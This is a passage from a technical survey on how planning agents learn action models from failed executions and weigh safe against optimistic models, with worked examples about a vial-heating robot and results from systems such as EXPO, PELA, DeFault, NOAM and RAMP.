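This matters most for the improved planners, because they all rely on the full model. Suppose the robot's learned model lacks the precondition *open* for heating, and a closed vial bursts. Because the model doesn't list bursting as an outcome, the all-outcomes determinization creates no action for it, FF-Hindsight never samples it, and RFF assigns it zero probability. Allowing more exceptions doesn't help, since every exception must be a listed outcome. Trevizan and Veloso similarly note that full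 policies never fail if the model describes the environment correctly.

Optimism is also less harmful when the outcome it assumes is unlikely but possible. If a passenger boards successfully one time in twenty, an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, after twenty attempts on average. But a closed vial in a heater with an interlock will never get hot, so if FF-Replan has stored *heat* as the action for that state, it will repeat the command forever. Random tie-breaking cannot end this loop, because FF-Replan doesn't call the planner again for a state in its table.

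The competition results are more relevant when a learned model lacks a rare chance outcome. If open vials crack one time in fifty, twenty recorded runs have a 67% chance of containing no crack. From such runs, a learner would produce a model in which heating always works, the same model that likeliest-outcome determinization produces. The robot would then take the same risks as FF-Replan did on the road without spare tyres.

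The results from domains without dead ends probably also transfer to some extent, since replanning can often get around a model error that does no lasting damage. For domains with dead ends, the improved planners' results are probably too favourable, because those planners had a complete list of possible accidents.

A model error is easier to deal with than chance in one respect, because a robot can correct its model after a failure. If a vial bursts and the robot learns that a vial must be open before it is heated, it can avoid breaking another in the same way. In the competition, blocks kept slipping a quarter of the time, no matter how many slips had already occurred.

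## Learning from failed executions

A robot that replans with a faulty model can burst one vial after another, so it eventually has to correct the model. Some errors take only one observation to correct. If the model lists heating as an effect of opening a vial, the robot can delete this effect as soon as it finds a freshly opened vial cold. A missing precondition is harder to identify, because a failed action does not show which condition was unmet.

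### What a failure reveals

The conservative learner treats a fact as a candidate precondition if it held every time the action worked. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* adds failures to this scheme. If the agent tries action *a* in state *s*, then

pre(*a*) ⊆ *s* if the action works, and

pre(*a*) ⊄ *s* if it fails.

After a success, the learner can delete every candidate precondition that was false in *s*, but a failure implies only that at least one of those candidates is a real precondition.

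Suppose the vial robot has heated one vial successfully with the lamp on. It has five candidates (open, full, cold, undelivered and lamp on), and any subset of them could be the real preconditions, which makes 32 possibilities. The heater has the interlock, so failed attempts do no damage:

| Next attempt | Result | What the robot can conclude | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|---|
| sealed, full vial, lamp off | fails | heating requires an open vial, a lit lamp or both | 24 |
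| open, full vial, lamp off | works | the lamp does not matter, so the vial must be open | 8 |
| open, empty vial, lamp off | fails | the vial must be full | 4 |

The first failure is ambiguous because two candidate preconditions are false, and the robot can interpret it only after the success that follows. In the last attempt, only one candidate is false, so the robot immediately learns that it is a real precondition.

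An agent usually learns more from a success than from a failure. Suppose any subset of the candidate preconditions could be the true set, and *k* of the candidates are false when the agent tries the action. A success would leave only 1/2^*k* of the possible sets, and a failure would rule out only that fraction. With ten false candidates, a failure eliminates less than a thousandth of the possible sets. An agent therefore learns most from a failure when the situation differs in only one respect from one in which the action worked.

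Learning from failures also makes it harder to keep track of which preconditions are still possible. The conservative learner needs only one set of preconditions per action. A learner that uses failures must also track the weakest preconditions that explain them, and there can be many of these. After the first failure above there were two, an open vial or a lit lamp. Each further ambiguous failure can split every remaining explanation, so their number can grow exponentially.

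Together, these explanations form an optimistic model, which allows an action wherever at least one of them allows it. If a planner finds no plan even with this model, the problem has no solution, whereas finding no plan with the safe model doesn't prove that. Failures never make the safe model less restrictive, but they make the optimistic one more restrictive, which helps the agent recognise impossible tasks. If no explanation fits all the records, the agent can conclude that the records contain errors or that the real action is too complicated for its type of model.

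### How many failures it can take

An optimistic learner assumes that an action will work unless its experience rules this out, so it may fail many times before it succeeds once. Suppose a machine starts only when 20 switches are in the right positions. Each failed attempt rules out only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, because any of the switches could have been wrong. In the worst case the learner fails more than a million times, and each additional switch doubles that number.

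*Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* (Walsh and Littman, 2008) shows that an agent cannot, in general, learn STRIPS actions efficiently from its own experience, and gives two conditions under which it can.

Limiting the number of preconditions also limits the number of failures. If at most two of the 20 switches matter, there are only 801 possible preconditions (one empty set, 40 single positions and 760 pairs). An optimistic agent tries the action only in states that satisfy at least one remaining possibility. Each failure therefore eliminates at least one possibility, but never the true one, so the agent fails at most 800 times.

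The other is a teacher who demonstrates solutions on demand. For the machine with 20 switches, one demonstration reveals a combination that works.

Stern and Juba cite Kakade's thesis *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) for the related result that even simple environments that STRIPS could describe can force a learner to explore exponentially many paths. Stern and Juba's learner avoids this problem because someone else supplies the successful executions and because its model only has to be good enough for most problems.

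In *Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning*, Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern extend the positive result to other types of models. Their agent plans with the most permissive model that its observations allow, executes the plan, and deletes every predicted outcome that turns out to be wrong. If the possible models form a chain that is not too long, from the most permissive to the strictest, the agent makes at most a polynomial number of mistakes. It doesn't have to learn the whole model, only enough to find one plan for each problem it faces.

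This bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when it makes them. A robot could work without error for years and then fail when it receives a new type of task. Mehta and colleagues intend the method for settings where mistakes do relatively little harm, and cite flying real helicopters as a case where even a polynomial number of mistakes would be too many.

They also describe an agent that learns in advance by setting itself problems that lead to states where its model allows two different outcomes for an action, and then trying that action. But their proof assumes that the agent can always return to the state it came from, which excludes experiments that can't be undone, such as one that bursts the only vial.

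### Experimenting after a failure

An agent can reduce failures by choosing its next attempt carefully. *Learning by Experimentation* (Gil, 1994) describes EXPO, a system that begins experimenting when an action has an unexpected result.

EXPO checks the known preconditions and effects of every action. If the preconditions held but the action did not work, EXPO assumes that a precondition is missing from the model. It then proceeds as follows:

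1. It looks up which facts held in all earlier successful executions of the action. These are the candidates.
2. It sets up situations in which the known preconditions and some of the candidates hold, and tries the action again.
3. If none of these experiments works, it compares the failed attempt with one particular earlier success and tests the differences. This is necessary because the summary of earlier successes may have left out the relevant fact.
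4. If that fails too, it asks a person for help.

EXPO looks for missing effects in a similar way. When a fact has changed unexpectedly, any action executed since EXPO last observed that fact could be responsible, so EXPO repeats those actions while monitoring the fact.

Gil tested EXPO on a robot domain with 14 rules and a manufacturing domain with 120, after randomly deleting some of the preconditions. With 20% of the preconditions missing from the robot domain, EXPO could carry out its plans for all the test problems after training on 40 other problems. It had not found every missing precondition by then, but the test problems did not depend on the ones it still lacked.

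With 50% missing, training helped much less in one case, and very few test plans worked. The training problems had never required the knowledge that the test problems needed. When Gil let EXPO train on the test problems as well, it learned one more precondition, and then all the plans worked. As in Childsnack, a single omission had made most plans fail.

A failed experiment can do lasting damage, and the robot cannot tell in advance which experiments are safe. Suppose a sealed vial has burst with the lamp off. If the robot tests the seal first, it learns the missing precondition without further damage, but if it tests the lamp first, another vial bursts. EXPO also requires deterministic actions and reliable observations on demand.

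### Learning without seeing everything

So far, the learner has known the state in which each action failed. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* describes a method for agents that see only part of the state. The method, a form of *logical filtering*, keeps track of every combination of a possible state and a possible action model. After each action, it computes the next state under each model. After each observation, it deletes the combinations that the observation contradicts.

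For example, an agent behind a locked door has three keys, one of which fits. It starts with three possible models, one for each key. The agent tries the first key and the door stays locked, so it deletes the model in which that key fits. If the second key also fails, only one model remains, and the agent knows before trying the third key that it will work.

The method is more useful when the agent is also unsure of the state. Suppose the vial robot cannot see whether the vial is sealed, and the heater does not start. One explanation is that the vial is sealed and heating requires an open vial. Another is that the vial is open and heating requires a lit lamp. The robot keeps both explanations, and if it later finds that the vial was open, it deletes the first.

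The number of combinations can be enormous, so the method represents them with a logical formula instead of a list. In experiments, it learned the exact effects of some actions in domains with more than 100 facts.

However, the fast versions only work in special cases. One requires the agent to already know the preconditions and to observe when an action fails. Another requires every action to succeed, as in expert demonstrations. Neither handles the hardest case, in which the preconditions are unknown and some actions fail. A general version can, but it may take exponential time.

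### Preventing failures or learning to recover

In *Completable Planning* (1996), Gervasio and Dejong distinguish *preventive* learning from *curative* learning. A preventive learner, such as EXPO, diagnoses a failure and corrects the model so that the failure does not happen again. A curative learner leaves the model as it is and learns what to do after the failure. It adds a branch to the plan for that outcome and reuses the branch whenever the outcome occurs again.

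Curative learning lets the agent continue with its task immediately, without a diagnosis, which can take a lot of work or be wrong. In a factory, for instance, a curative learner could find a way to keep producing after a machine breaks down, while a preventive learner might stop production to look for the cause.

The disadvantage of a curative approach is that the agent never learns to avoid failures it can't recover from. Gervasio and Dejong write that a preventive approach may lose a handful of robots over a cliff, while a curative one may lose whole armies. A robot that learned only to fetch a spare vial after each burst would keep bursting vials. Gervasio and Dejong suggest combining the two approaches, with the agent recovering first and diagnosing the problem later, when it has time.

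### Learning the risk of each action

*Integrating Planning, Execution, and Learning to Improve Plan Execution* (Jiménez, Fernández and Borrajo, 2013) describes PELA, a system that recovers from failures and learns to avoid them. PELA estimates how often an action fails in different circumstances instead of looking for the cause of each failure.

PELA begins with an ordinary action model that describes what each action does when it works. It executes its plans and gives every execution one of three labels:

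- *success*, if the next state is the one the model predicts
- *failure*, if the next state is different but the planner finds a new plan from there
- *dead end*, if the next state is different and the planner finds no plan.

For each action, PELA then learns a decision tree that predicts the label from facts about the state. In one example, a car can get a flat tyre on any drive and can replace it only where there is a spare. From 352 drives, PELA learned a tree with a single test:

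| Spare tyre at the destination? | Success | Failure | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 97 | 129 | 0 |
| no | 62 | 0 | 64 |

PELA converts these counts into costs for a classical planner. If *s* of *n* executions in a branch of the tree succeeded, and none ended in a dead end, it estimates the probability of success and the cost of the action as

*p* = (1 + *s*) / (2 + *n*) and cost = −log *p*.

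With the added 1 and 2, an action that PELA has never tried gets a probability of one half. The probability that a whole plan runs without a surprise is the product of its actions' probabilities. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum of costs, which existing planners can minimise much more easily. Driving to a place with a spare has a probability of 98/228, or 43%, which gives a cost of 0.84. Two such drives have a total cost of 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of 18%.

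If any execution in a branch led to a dead end, PELA sets the cost to infinity (999,999,999 in practice). In the example, drives to places without a spare succeeded in 62 of 126 cases (49%), slightly more often than drives to places with one. A planner that considered only the success rate would prefer drives to places without a spare, even though the other 64 ended in a dead end.

The same method could stop the vial robot from repeatedly sending commands to a heater that will not start. Suppose the robot has heated ten open vials and failed to heat ten sealed ones. If the tree separates the two cases, heating costs 0.09 for an open vial and 2.5 for a sealed one. A planner that minimises cost will open the vial first, although the model still does not list *open* as a precondition.

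PELA changes only the costs of actions (or, for a probabilistic planner, their probabilities) and never removes an action from the model, so the planner can still use a high-cost action if there is no alternative. This avoids cases where a safe action model would leave the planner with no plan, but PELA doesn't guarantee that its plans are safe.

### What PELA gained

Jiménez and colleagues tested PELA in six simulated domains. For each domain, they trained it on small problems and then tested it on 15 larger ones, with 30 runs per problem. They compared four combinations of planner and model:

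- a classical planner with the original model, which replans after every surprise, as FF-Replan does
- a classical planner with PELA's costs
- a probabilistic planner, GPT, with PELA's probabilities
- GPT with the true probabilities.

The table shows how many of the 450 runs in each domain reached the goal:

| Domain | Dead ends | Plain replanning | PELA's costs | PELA's probabilities | True probabilities |
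|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 443 | 450 | 390 | 390 |
| Slippery-gripper | no | 369 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Rovers | no | 450 | 421 | 270 | 270 |
| Openstacks | yes | 0 | 90 | 300 | 450 |
| Triangle-tireworld | yes | 5 | 50 | 373 | 304 |
| Satellite | yes | 0 | 300 | 300 | 420 |

In domains without dead ends, plain replanning did well, and learning mainly affected planning time. In Slippery-gripper, a robot that paints blocks may wet its gripper, which makes it more likely to drop them. Plain replanning skips drying the gripper because that step makes the plan longer, then loses time to repeated failures. With PELA's costs, the planner includes the step, and average planning time per solved run fell from about 100 seconds to 10.

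In Rovers, learning worsened performance. Vehicles sometimes fail to move between two points, but replanning is so fast that these failures hardly matter. Planning with the learned costs took about 830 seconds per solved run, compared with 63 for plain replanning, and solved 29 fewer runs. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a more accurate model is not always worth the extra planning time.

In domains with dead ends, plain replanning almost always failed. Openstacks has a shortcut that sets up a machine and makes a product in one step, but it can lead to a dead end. In Satellite, taking a picture without calibrating the instrument carries the same risk. The original model does not include these risks, so the planner took the shortcut every time. In Triangle-tireworld, the shortest route lacks spare tyres.

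The Triangle-tireworld results also show that the planner can matter as much as what the agent has learned. PELA gave both planners information from the same decision trees, but the classical planner solved 50 runs and GPT solved 373. Jiménez and colleagues note that the classical planner is not guaranteed to find the best plan, so it may choose a risky route even when the costs favour a safer one.

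Surprisingly, GPT did better with PELA's probabilities than with the true ones, 373 runs to 304. One possible reason is that PELA exaggerates the danger. It gives a success probability of 0.001 to any action that has led to a dead end, even one that works half the time. Pineda and Zilberstein also found that pessimism about flat tyres worked well on a triangular road map.

These domains favour learning because Jiménez and colleagues chose or modified them so that the shortest plan was not the most reliable. They created the versions of Rovers, Openstacks and Satellite for this evaluation. The results therefore show how much learning can help when short plans are risky, but not how often they are.

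### What PELA has to experience first

What PELA learns depends on which actions it tries. Jiménez and colleagues compared several ways of collecting experience. An agent that only followed its planner's advice rarely dried the gripper, so it learned little about how a dry gripper performs. An agent that chose actions at random almost never took a picture in Satellite, because taking one requires several other actions first, in the right order. Mixing planned and random actions often worked better.

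The choice between planned and random actions was especially important when PELA had to learn while solving problems. Jiménez and colleagues tried five mixtures of the two, with PELA updating its model after every 50 actions. In Openstacks, PELA solved all 30 test problems with every mixture. In Satellite, it solved all 30 with one mixture and none with the other four. In Triangle-tireworld, it solved at most two with any mixture, while a planner with the true model solved 15. When PELA followed its planner there, all its experience came from the shortest routes, so it did not learn that other routes were safer.

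PELA also has to enter a dead end before it can learn to avoid it. The tree for the tyre example required 64 stranded cars. Such failures do no harm in a simulator that restarts after each one, but a laboratory with one irreplaceable sample cannot collect this kind of data.

The dead-end label can also be wrong, because it depends on PELA's model and planner. If the model lacks an action that would rescue the agent, PELA labels a recoverable failure as a dead end and avoids the action that led to it. PELA can also label a real dead end as an ordinary failure, which happens when the model contains a rescue that does not work in reality. PELA counts any action with exactly the predicted result as a success, even if the goal is no longer reachable afterwards.

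The label also depends on what is available at the time. If the vial robot has three spares, PELA labels the first three bursts as failures, because the planner can use another vial, and only the fourth as a dead end. The heater did the same thing each time, but PELA assigns an infinite cost to heating a sealed vial only after the last vial is gone.

### Revising a simulator

PELA can relate failures only to facts its model can express. If vials crack because of invisible faults in the glass, PELA can learn how often this happens, but not why. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes an agent that can add new hidden quantities to its model, which is a physics simulator. A language model writes code for anything the simulator lacks, such as glue, wind or heat.

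When a prediction fails, the agent can replay its recorded actions in the simulator and compare the result with what it observed. It first tries to explain any differences by changing numerical parameters, such as the strength of a fan. If no values fit, it changes the code. For example, two glued blocks may come apart in one attempt and hold together in another, although they looked the same beforehand. The agent can then add a variable for how long the blocks have been touching, with a rule that the glue holds after a certain time. It estimates this time from its successes and failures.

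The experiments covered five simulated domains, with five runs in each. In every run, the agent practised on one or two tasks and then had to solve a new one. All versions of the agent used the same language model, Claude Opus 5:

| Agent | Runs solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |
| EMPIRIC without built-in parameter estimation | 20 |
| writes its own simulator from scratch, with access to a physics engine | 16 |
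| acts directly on what it observes | 16 |
| acts directly, with access to the scene and physics engine | 14 |
| receives the correct simulator | 25 |

EMPIRIC solved as many runs as the agent with the correct simulator. It needed 12% to 74% more steps in four domains and 8% fewer in the fifth. Many of the simpler agents' failures came from applying what they had seen to situations where it did not hold. In a task with falling dominoes, several agents treated a curved row like a straight one. They did not account for how a domino hit at an angle can turn instead of falling forward.

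The comparison shows that a good way of building and testing models can help an agent make better use of the same kind of experience that the simpler agents had. It does not isolate the value of learning from failures, because the simpler agents could also learn from what happened, and some of them wrote their own predictive models.

The two weakened versions of EMPIRIC still solved every run in the domains where the agent fills and heats jugs or moves a ball with fans, because cautious actions could make up for an inaccurate estimate. They did worst in a domain where the agent releases balloons from a box so that the box settles at a certain height. EMPIRIC solved all five of these runs, while the version without explicit uncertainty solved three and the version without parameter estimation solved two. In all five failures, a balloon burst on the ceiling. The agent cannot undo a release,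 so it cannot correct an overshoot.

In one of these runs, the agent relied on a simulation in which the balloons stayed 15 millimetres below the ceiling, although its earlier predictions had been wrong by more than that. The full version used its past errors to reject a release with such a small margin. An agent can therefore learn from a failed prediction even if it cannot yet correct the model, by using the size of the error to decide how much room to leave.

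Failures in EMPIRIC's practice tasks had limited consequences, because the agent could restart the tasks after a burst. EMPIRIC's method also takes more computation. A typical run took 107 minutes and 162 language model calls, compared with 64 minutes and 115 calls for the agent that acted directly.

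## Lowering the risk of failure without removing it

An agent that knows where its action model has gaps can plan around them without rejecting every plan that might fail. Weber (2011) lists the alternatives as ignoring the gaps, asking an expert, and learning by trial and error.

Suppose that, in the vial robot's model, heating definitely requires a full vial but may or may not also require an open one. The plan heat–open–pour works only if a closed vial can be heated, while open–heat–pour works either way, so the robot should open the vial first. It can choose this order before it has broken anything, whereas PELA raises the cost of an action only after that action fails.

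A model of this kind describes an *incomplete domain*. For each action, it lists known preconditions and effects, as well as possible ones, which may not be real. With *n* possibilities, the domain has 2ⁿ versions, one of which is correct. A learner can supply the list of possible preconditions, since the conservative rule keeps every fact that the records have not ruled out. A safe action model treats all of these facts as real preconditions, so its plans work in every version. Other planners accept plans that fail in some versions and try to keep the number of such versions small.

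### Counting the risks in a plan

Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, propose comparing several plans and choosing one with few risks. They assume that everything in the model is true but that the model may omit some preconditions and effects. A plan that works according to such a model can still fail in two ways:

- An action has an unlisted precondition that is false when the agent tries it.
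- An action has an unlisted effect that undoes something a later action or the goal needs.

If no plan works according to the model, the agent can consider plans that rely on an effect the model doesn't list, or that contain an action whose listed preconditions seem false. Garland and Lesh count these as risks too, and note that doing nothing may then be better.

The order of the actions can change the number of risks. Suppose the robot has to open a sealed vial and print a label. If it opens the vial first, printing might close the vial again. If it prints first, printing might break the seal that opening requires, and opening might spoil the label. In both orders, each of the two actions could also have an unlisted precondition, so the first order has three risks and the second has four. An expert can remove some of these risks, for example by stating that printing never affects the vial.

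The algorithm finds the risks in a single backward pass through the plan, much as PLANEX computes its kernels. Garland and Lesh prove that a plan without risks cannot fail. A plan with risks may still succeed, and having fewer risks does not always make a plan safer. For instance, a longer plan may happen to contain an action that repairs damage done by another.

Their follow-up paper, *Continuous Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (2002), gives success rates for two large sets of plans, which differed in the order or choice of their actions. About 75% of the plans worked. Generating two plans and choosing the one with fewer risks raised the success rate to about 80%, and among the 10% of plans with the fewest risks, it was above 85%. The gain is modest, but it required no information about where the gaps were.

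The follow-up also shows how monitoring can reduce the remaining risk. For each fact, the agent keeps a list of everything that could have made its belief about that fact wrong, and it clears the list when a sensor reports the fact's value. For example, after a robot opens a vial, it may be unsure whether the action worked until it looks at the vial. A monitor could use these lists to decide what to check, starting with facts that have long lists and that later actions need.

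### How DeFault labels a plan

Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, consider risk during the search for a plan instead of comparing finished plans. Their planner, DeFault, labels each action *aₜ* with the versions of the domain in which the plan will have failed by that point:

fail(*aₜ*) = fail(*aₜ₋₁*) ∨ ⋁ false(*p*) ∨ ⋁ (false(*p*′) ∧ needs(*aₜ*, *p*′))

Here *p* stands for each known precondition of the action and *p*′ for each possible one. The label false(*p*) covers the versions in which *p* does not hold at that point, and needs(*aₜ*, *p*′) covers those in which *p*′ is a precondition. After each action, DeFault updates the labels of the facts. For example, if an action may make *p* false, DeFault expands false(*p*) to include the versions in which the action does so.

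Weber and Bryce illustrate this with three actions and four facts. At the start *p* and *q* are true, and the goal is *g*.

| Action | Needs | May need | Makes true | May make true | Makes false | May make false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | *p*, *q* | *r* | – | *r* | – | *p* |
| b | *p* | – | *r* | – | *p* | *q* |
| c | *r* | *q* | *g* | – | – | – |

The table contains five possibilities, so there are 2⁵ = 32 versions of the domain. For the plan a–b–c, the labels are:

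- a fails if it needs *r*, because *r* is false at the start.
- b fails if a has failed or has made *p* false.
- c fails if an earlier action has failed, or if b has made *q* false and c needs *q*.

The plan therefore works only if a neither needs *r* nor makes *p* false, which is true in one of four combinations. Three of the four combinations of b's effect on *q* and c's need for *q* are harmless. Whether a makes *r* true doesn't matter, so both possibilities count. The plan works in 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 versions and fails in the other 26.

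The same rules give these results for the two shorter plans:

| Plan | Fails if | Failing versions, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| a–b–c | a needs *r*, or a makes *p* false, or b makes *q* false and c needs *q* | 26 |
| a–c | a needs *r*, or a does not make *r* true | 24 |
| b–c | b makes *q* false and c needs *q* | 8 |

An optimistic planner assumes that actions do not need their possible preconditions and that helpful possible effects occur. Because b–c and a–c both have two steps, it has no basis for choosing b–c, even though b–c works in three times as many versions.

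Counting versions can take too long when there are thousands of possibilities. DeFault can instead count *diagnoses*, which are the smallest combinations of possibilities that make the plan fail. The plan a–b–c has three diagnoses, and b–c has one. A diagnosis with one possibility covers half of all versions and one with two covers a quarter, so DeFault prioritizes avoiding the shorter ones.

DeFault mainly follows an estimate of how many more actions the plan needs. It uses the labels to choose between options that look equally close to the goal, rather than to search for the most robust plan. In informal tests, Weber and Bryce found that the planner did much worse on large problems when it put robustness first.

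### What robustness costs

Weber and Bryce compared DeFault with an optimistic version that ignores the labels, using four domains with up to 10,000 possibilities per problem. In Bridges, for example, an agent collects treasure on a grid where some crossings may require a bridge and a troll may take everything collected so far.

The basic version of DeFault, which considers only diagnoses with a single possibility, found the more robust plan 629 times, and the optimistic planner found it 155 times. But DeFault solved far fewer problems within the limit of 20 minutes:

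| Problems solved | Optimistic planner | Basic DeFault |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways (chemical reactions in cells) | 509 | 175 |
| PARC Printer (routing paper through a printer) | 403 | 262 |
| Bridges | 374 | 244 |
| Barter World (trading items to cross a grid) | 465 | 394 |
| Total | 1,751 | 1,075 |

Counting versions exactly did not help. The DeFault variant that did this solved 1,005 problems, and its plans were about as robust as those of the basic variant. It found the better plan 189 times, compared with 208 times for the basic variant.

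DeFault accepts risky plans, so it did not refuse these unsolved problems. It often ran out of time or memory before finding a plan. An agent could run the optimistic planner in those cases.

The number of failing versions is also only a rough measure of risk, because it treats every version as equally likely. Suppose the lamp is off and the model lists a lit lamp as a possible precondition of opening, heating and pouring. The plan open–heat–pour then works in only one version in eight, although most people would guess that the lamp is irrelevant to all three actions.

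### Acting and learning with Goalie

Weber and Bryce's agent, Goalie, executes DeFault's plans and keeps what it learns in a logical formula. If an action changes the state, the action must have worked, so Goalie rules out every possible precondition that was false beforehand. It also records which possible effects occurred.

If nothing changes, the result can be ambiguous. Suppose Goalie tries action a at the start of the example, and afterwards *p* and *q* are still true and *r* is still false. It adds this to its formula:

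(the plan has failed ∧ a needs *r*) ∨ (a does not need *r* ∧ a does not make *r* true ∧ a does not make *p* false)

Goalie does not have to find out which explanation is right. If it is following the plan a–b–c, it can go on to b because *p* is still true, and it may reach the goal without learning more about a.

Goalie executes any action that might work, even if a later step in the plan is certain to fail, because it can learn about actions only by trying them. It replans when the next action is certain to fail or when it can infer that an earlier action failed.

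This approach can still lead to a loop if the planner is optimistic. Suppose the plan is a–c and a again changes nothing. Goalie cannot execute c without *r*, so it replans. The failure shows that a either needs *r* or has no effect on *r* and *p*, but Goalie passes the planner only individual preconditions and effects that are certain. The failure establishes none of these, so a deterministic planner may return a–c again, as with the robot that keeps sending commands to a heater with an interlock. DeFault would probably avoid the problem here because its labels favour b–c from the start.

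In the experiments, Goalie tended to fail and replan less often with DeFault than with the optimistic planner. With DeFault, it also needed fewer actions on tasks that took around 100 steps. Neither planner was clearly faster on tasks that took less than ten seconds in total. On tasks that took more time, the optimistic planner was often faster, sometimes by a factor of ten, although DeFault was faster on several hard problems.

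Goalie's learning rules assume that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, so the agent loses only that action and perhaps some time replanning. This favours the optimistic planner. If failed actions could burst vials, avoiding them would often be worth the extra planning time.

### A safe model and an optimistic one

An agent can also keep two models, as *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* proposes. The *sound* model is a safe action model, and the *complete* model is an optimistic one that never rules out a real solution.

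The complete model has to be non-deterministic because it covers every remaining version of the domain, and these versions can differ in the effects they give an action. For example, if the robot has only heated vials with the lamp on, its observations don't show whether heating also switches the lamp on. The complete model allows heating with the lamp off, so it must include one outcome where the lamp stays off and another where it comes on.

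An agent could use the two models in this order:

1. It looks for a plan with the sound model. If there is one, it executes it.
2. Otherwise it looks for a possible solution with the complete model. If there is one, the agent can try it, or ask for help if a failure would be too costly.
3. If the complete model has no solution either, the task is impossible and the agent stops.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* uses four domains to test how well its sound and complete models distinguish actions that work from actions that fail. It does not test how well an agent performs with either model. The complete model usually did better with few examples, and the sound model often overtook it with more. With enough examples, both models converge on the real one.

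### Systems with a fallback

NOAM, the online learner that Mordoch and colleagues built for numeric domains, follows a similar order. For each new problem, it plans first with its safe model and then, if necessary, with its optimistic model. If both fail, it explores, giving priority to actions whose success it cannot yet predict.

NOAM's optimistic model is not guaranteed to be complete. It estimates numeric preconditions by drawing boundaries between recorded successes and failures, and a boundary can exclude states in which the action would work. The planner may therefore find no plan for a problem that has a solution.

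Mordoch and colleagues let NOAM learn from 80 problems in each of nine domains and then tested its two models separately on 20 others. The table shows the share of test problems with each result:

| Domain | Safe model: solved | Safe model: no plan exists | Safe model: timeout | Optimistic model: solved | Optimistic model: plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97% | 3% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
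| Depots | 71% | 2% | 27% | 94% | 1% |
| Driverlog | 53% | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Farmland | 95% | 1% | 0% | 91% | 5% |
| Pogo | 81% | 17% | 2% | 24% | 76% |
| Rovers | 50% | 46% | 4% | 88% | 0% |
| Sailing | 71% | 0% | 29% | 63% | 17% |
| Satellite | 24% | 15% | 61% | 71% | 2% |
| Sword | 96% | 4% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

The safe model's main weakness was often planning time, not refusals. In Driverlog, for example, there were no refusals, but the planner ran out of time on 47% of problems. A faster planner could solve some of these problems without adding risk.

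The optimistic model was much better in Driverlog, Rovers and Satellite but much worse in Pogo, where the agent has to craft a pogo stick in Minecraft. Its precision in Pogo rounded to 1.00, yet 76% of its plans contained an action the agent could not execute. As in Childsnack, a high score for individual actions did not reliably predict whether plans would work.

In Sword, where the agent crafts a wooden sword, both models learned the wrong effect for crafting sticks. Crafting adds four sticks to the agent's supply, but the agent always started with none in training, so both models learned that crafting sets the number to four. This error is harmless in the safe model, which also requires the agent to have no sticks before crafting, so its prediction is always right. The optimistic model lacks this condition and predicts the wrong number whenever the agent already has some sticks.

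NOAM also did well while still learning. In Pogo, it solved 75% of the training problems on average, compared with 3% for a version that had only the safe model and explored at random. But planning with the safe model first can slow learning. In Rovers, a version that always used the optimistic model solved 66% of the training problems, compared with 56% for the full system. Mordoch and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent learned from riskier plans.

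*RAMP* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimistic model with *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. At the start of each attempt, RAMP looks for a plan with a safe model and executes it if it finds one. Otherwise, a learned policy chooses the actions. RAMP uses every attempt to improve both the safe model and the policy, so trial and error provides new evidence for the model, and the planner provides good examples for the policy.

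They compared RAMP with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in four domains with small and large problems. RAMP generally solved more problems and found shorter solutions. In the large Depot problems, PPO solved none. This is how the safe model performed within RAMP:

| Domain and problem size | Applicable cases the model recognises | Attempts solved by the planner | Planner timeouts |
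|---|---|---|---|
| Counters, small | 96% | 97 of 100 | 1 |
| Counters, large | 99% | 97 of 100 | 2 |
| Sailing, small | 70% | 87 of 100 | 1 |
| Sailing, large | 85% | 85 of 100 | 7 |
| Depot, small | 13% | 996 of 1,000 | 3 |
| Depot, large | 22% | 932 of 1,000 | 60 |
| Pogo, small | 68% | 170 of 300 | 110 |
| Pogo, large | 73% | fewer than 1 of 300 | 282 |

In the small Depot problems, the safe model allowed actions in only 13% of the cases where they were applicable, but the planner solved almost every problem after about four attempts. A very incomplete safe model can therefore still be useful if it covers the actions the agent's tasks require. This was easier in the experiment because the attempts in each setting drew on the same 50 problems and all had the same goal. In the large Pogo problems, the planner nearly always ran out of time, and RAMP did no better than PPO.

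An earlier version of the system shows that the safe model can help even when the agent doesn't use it to plan. Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning for Tackling Complex Tasks*, used the model to shorten successful runs by replacing several actions with one that leads to the same state. The policy then learned from the shortened runs. On the largest Pogo maps, PPO alone solved 68% of the problems after training on 50, PPO with these shortcuts 82%, and the full system with a planner 84%, so most of the gain came from the shortcuts.

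Both NOAM and RAMP can tolerate failures while exploring because a failed action leaves the state unchanged in their experiments. NOAM could make up to 50,000 failed attempts in a single exploration phase. The safe model guarantees only the plans made with it, and both systems start with no recorded runs, so most of the risk falls in the early attempts. The vial robot could learn this way if its heater had an interlock, but without one it might burst every vial before it had a useful safe model.

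## Which approach suits which setting

The choice between guaranteeing a safe plan in advance and replanning after failures depends first on what damage a failed action can do. Data, computing power and opportunities to practise also matter, mostly because they affect how often failures happen and how serious they are.

### When replanning does worse

FF-Replan did well where the goal always stayed within reach and much less well where it did not. Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic Planning vs Replanning*, asked which features of a problem make the difference. They call a problem *probabilistically interesting* if a planner that simplifies the probabilities away loses crucial information, and therefore does worse than one that keeps them. According to a summary in the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, three conditions have to hold:

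- Several routes lead from the start to the goal.
- The agent has a real choice between them. In at least one state, two actions lead to a given route with different probabilities.
- There is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially. Somewhere on the way to the goal, one action carries a higher risk of the dead end than another, and both still have some chance of reaching the goal.

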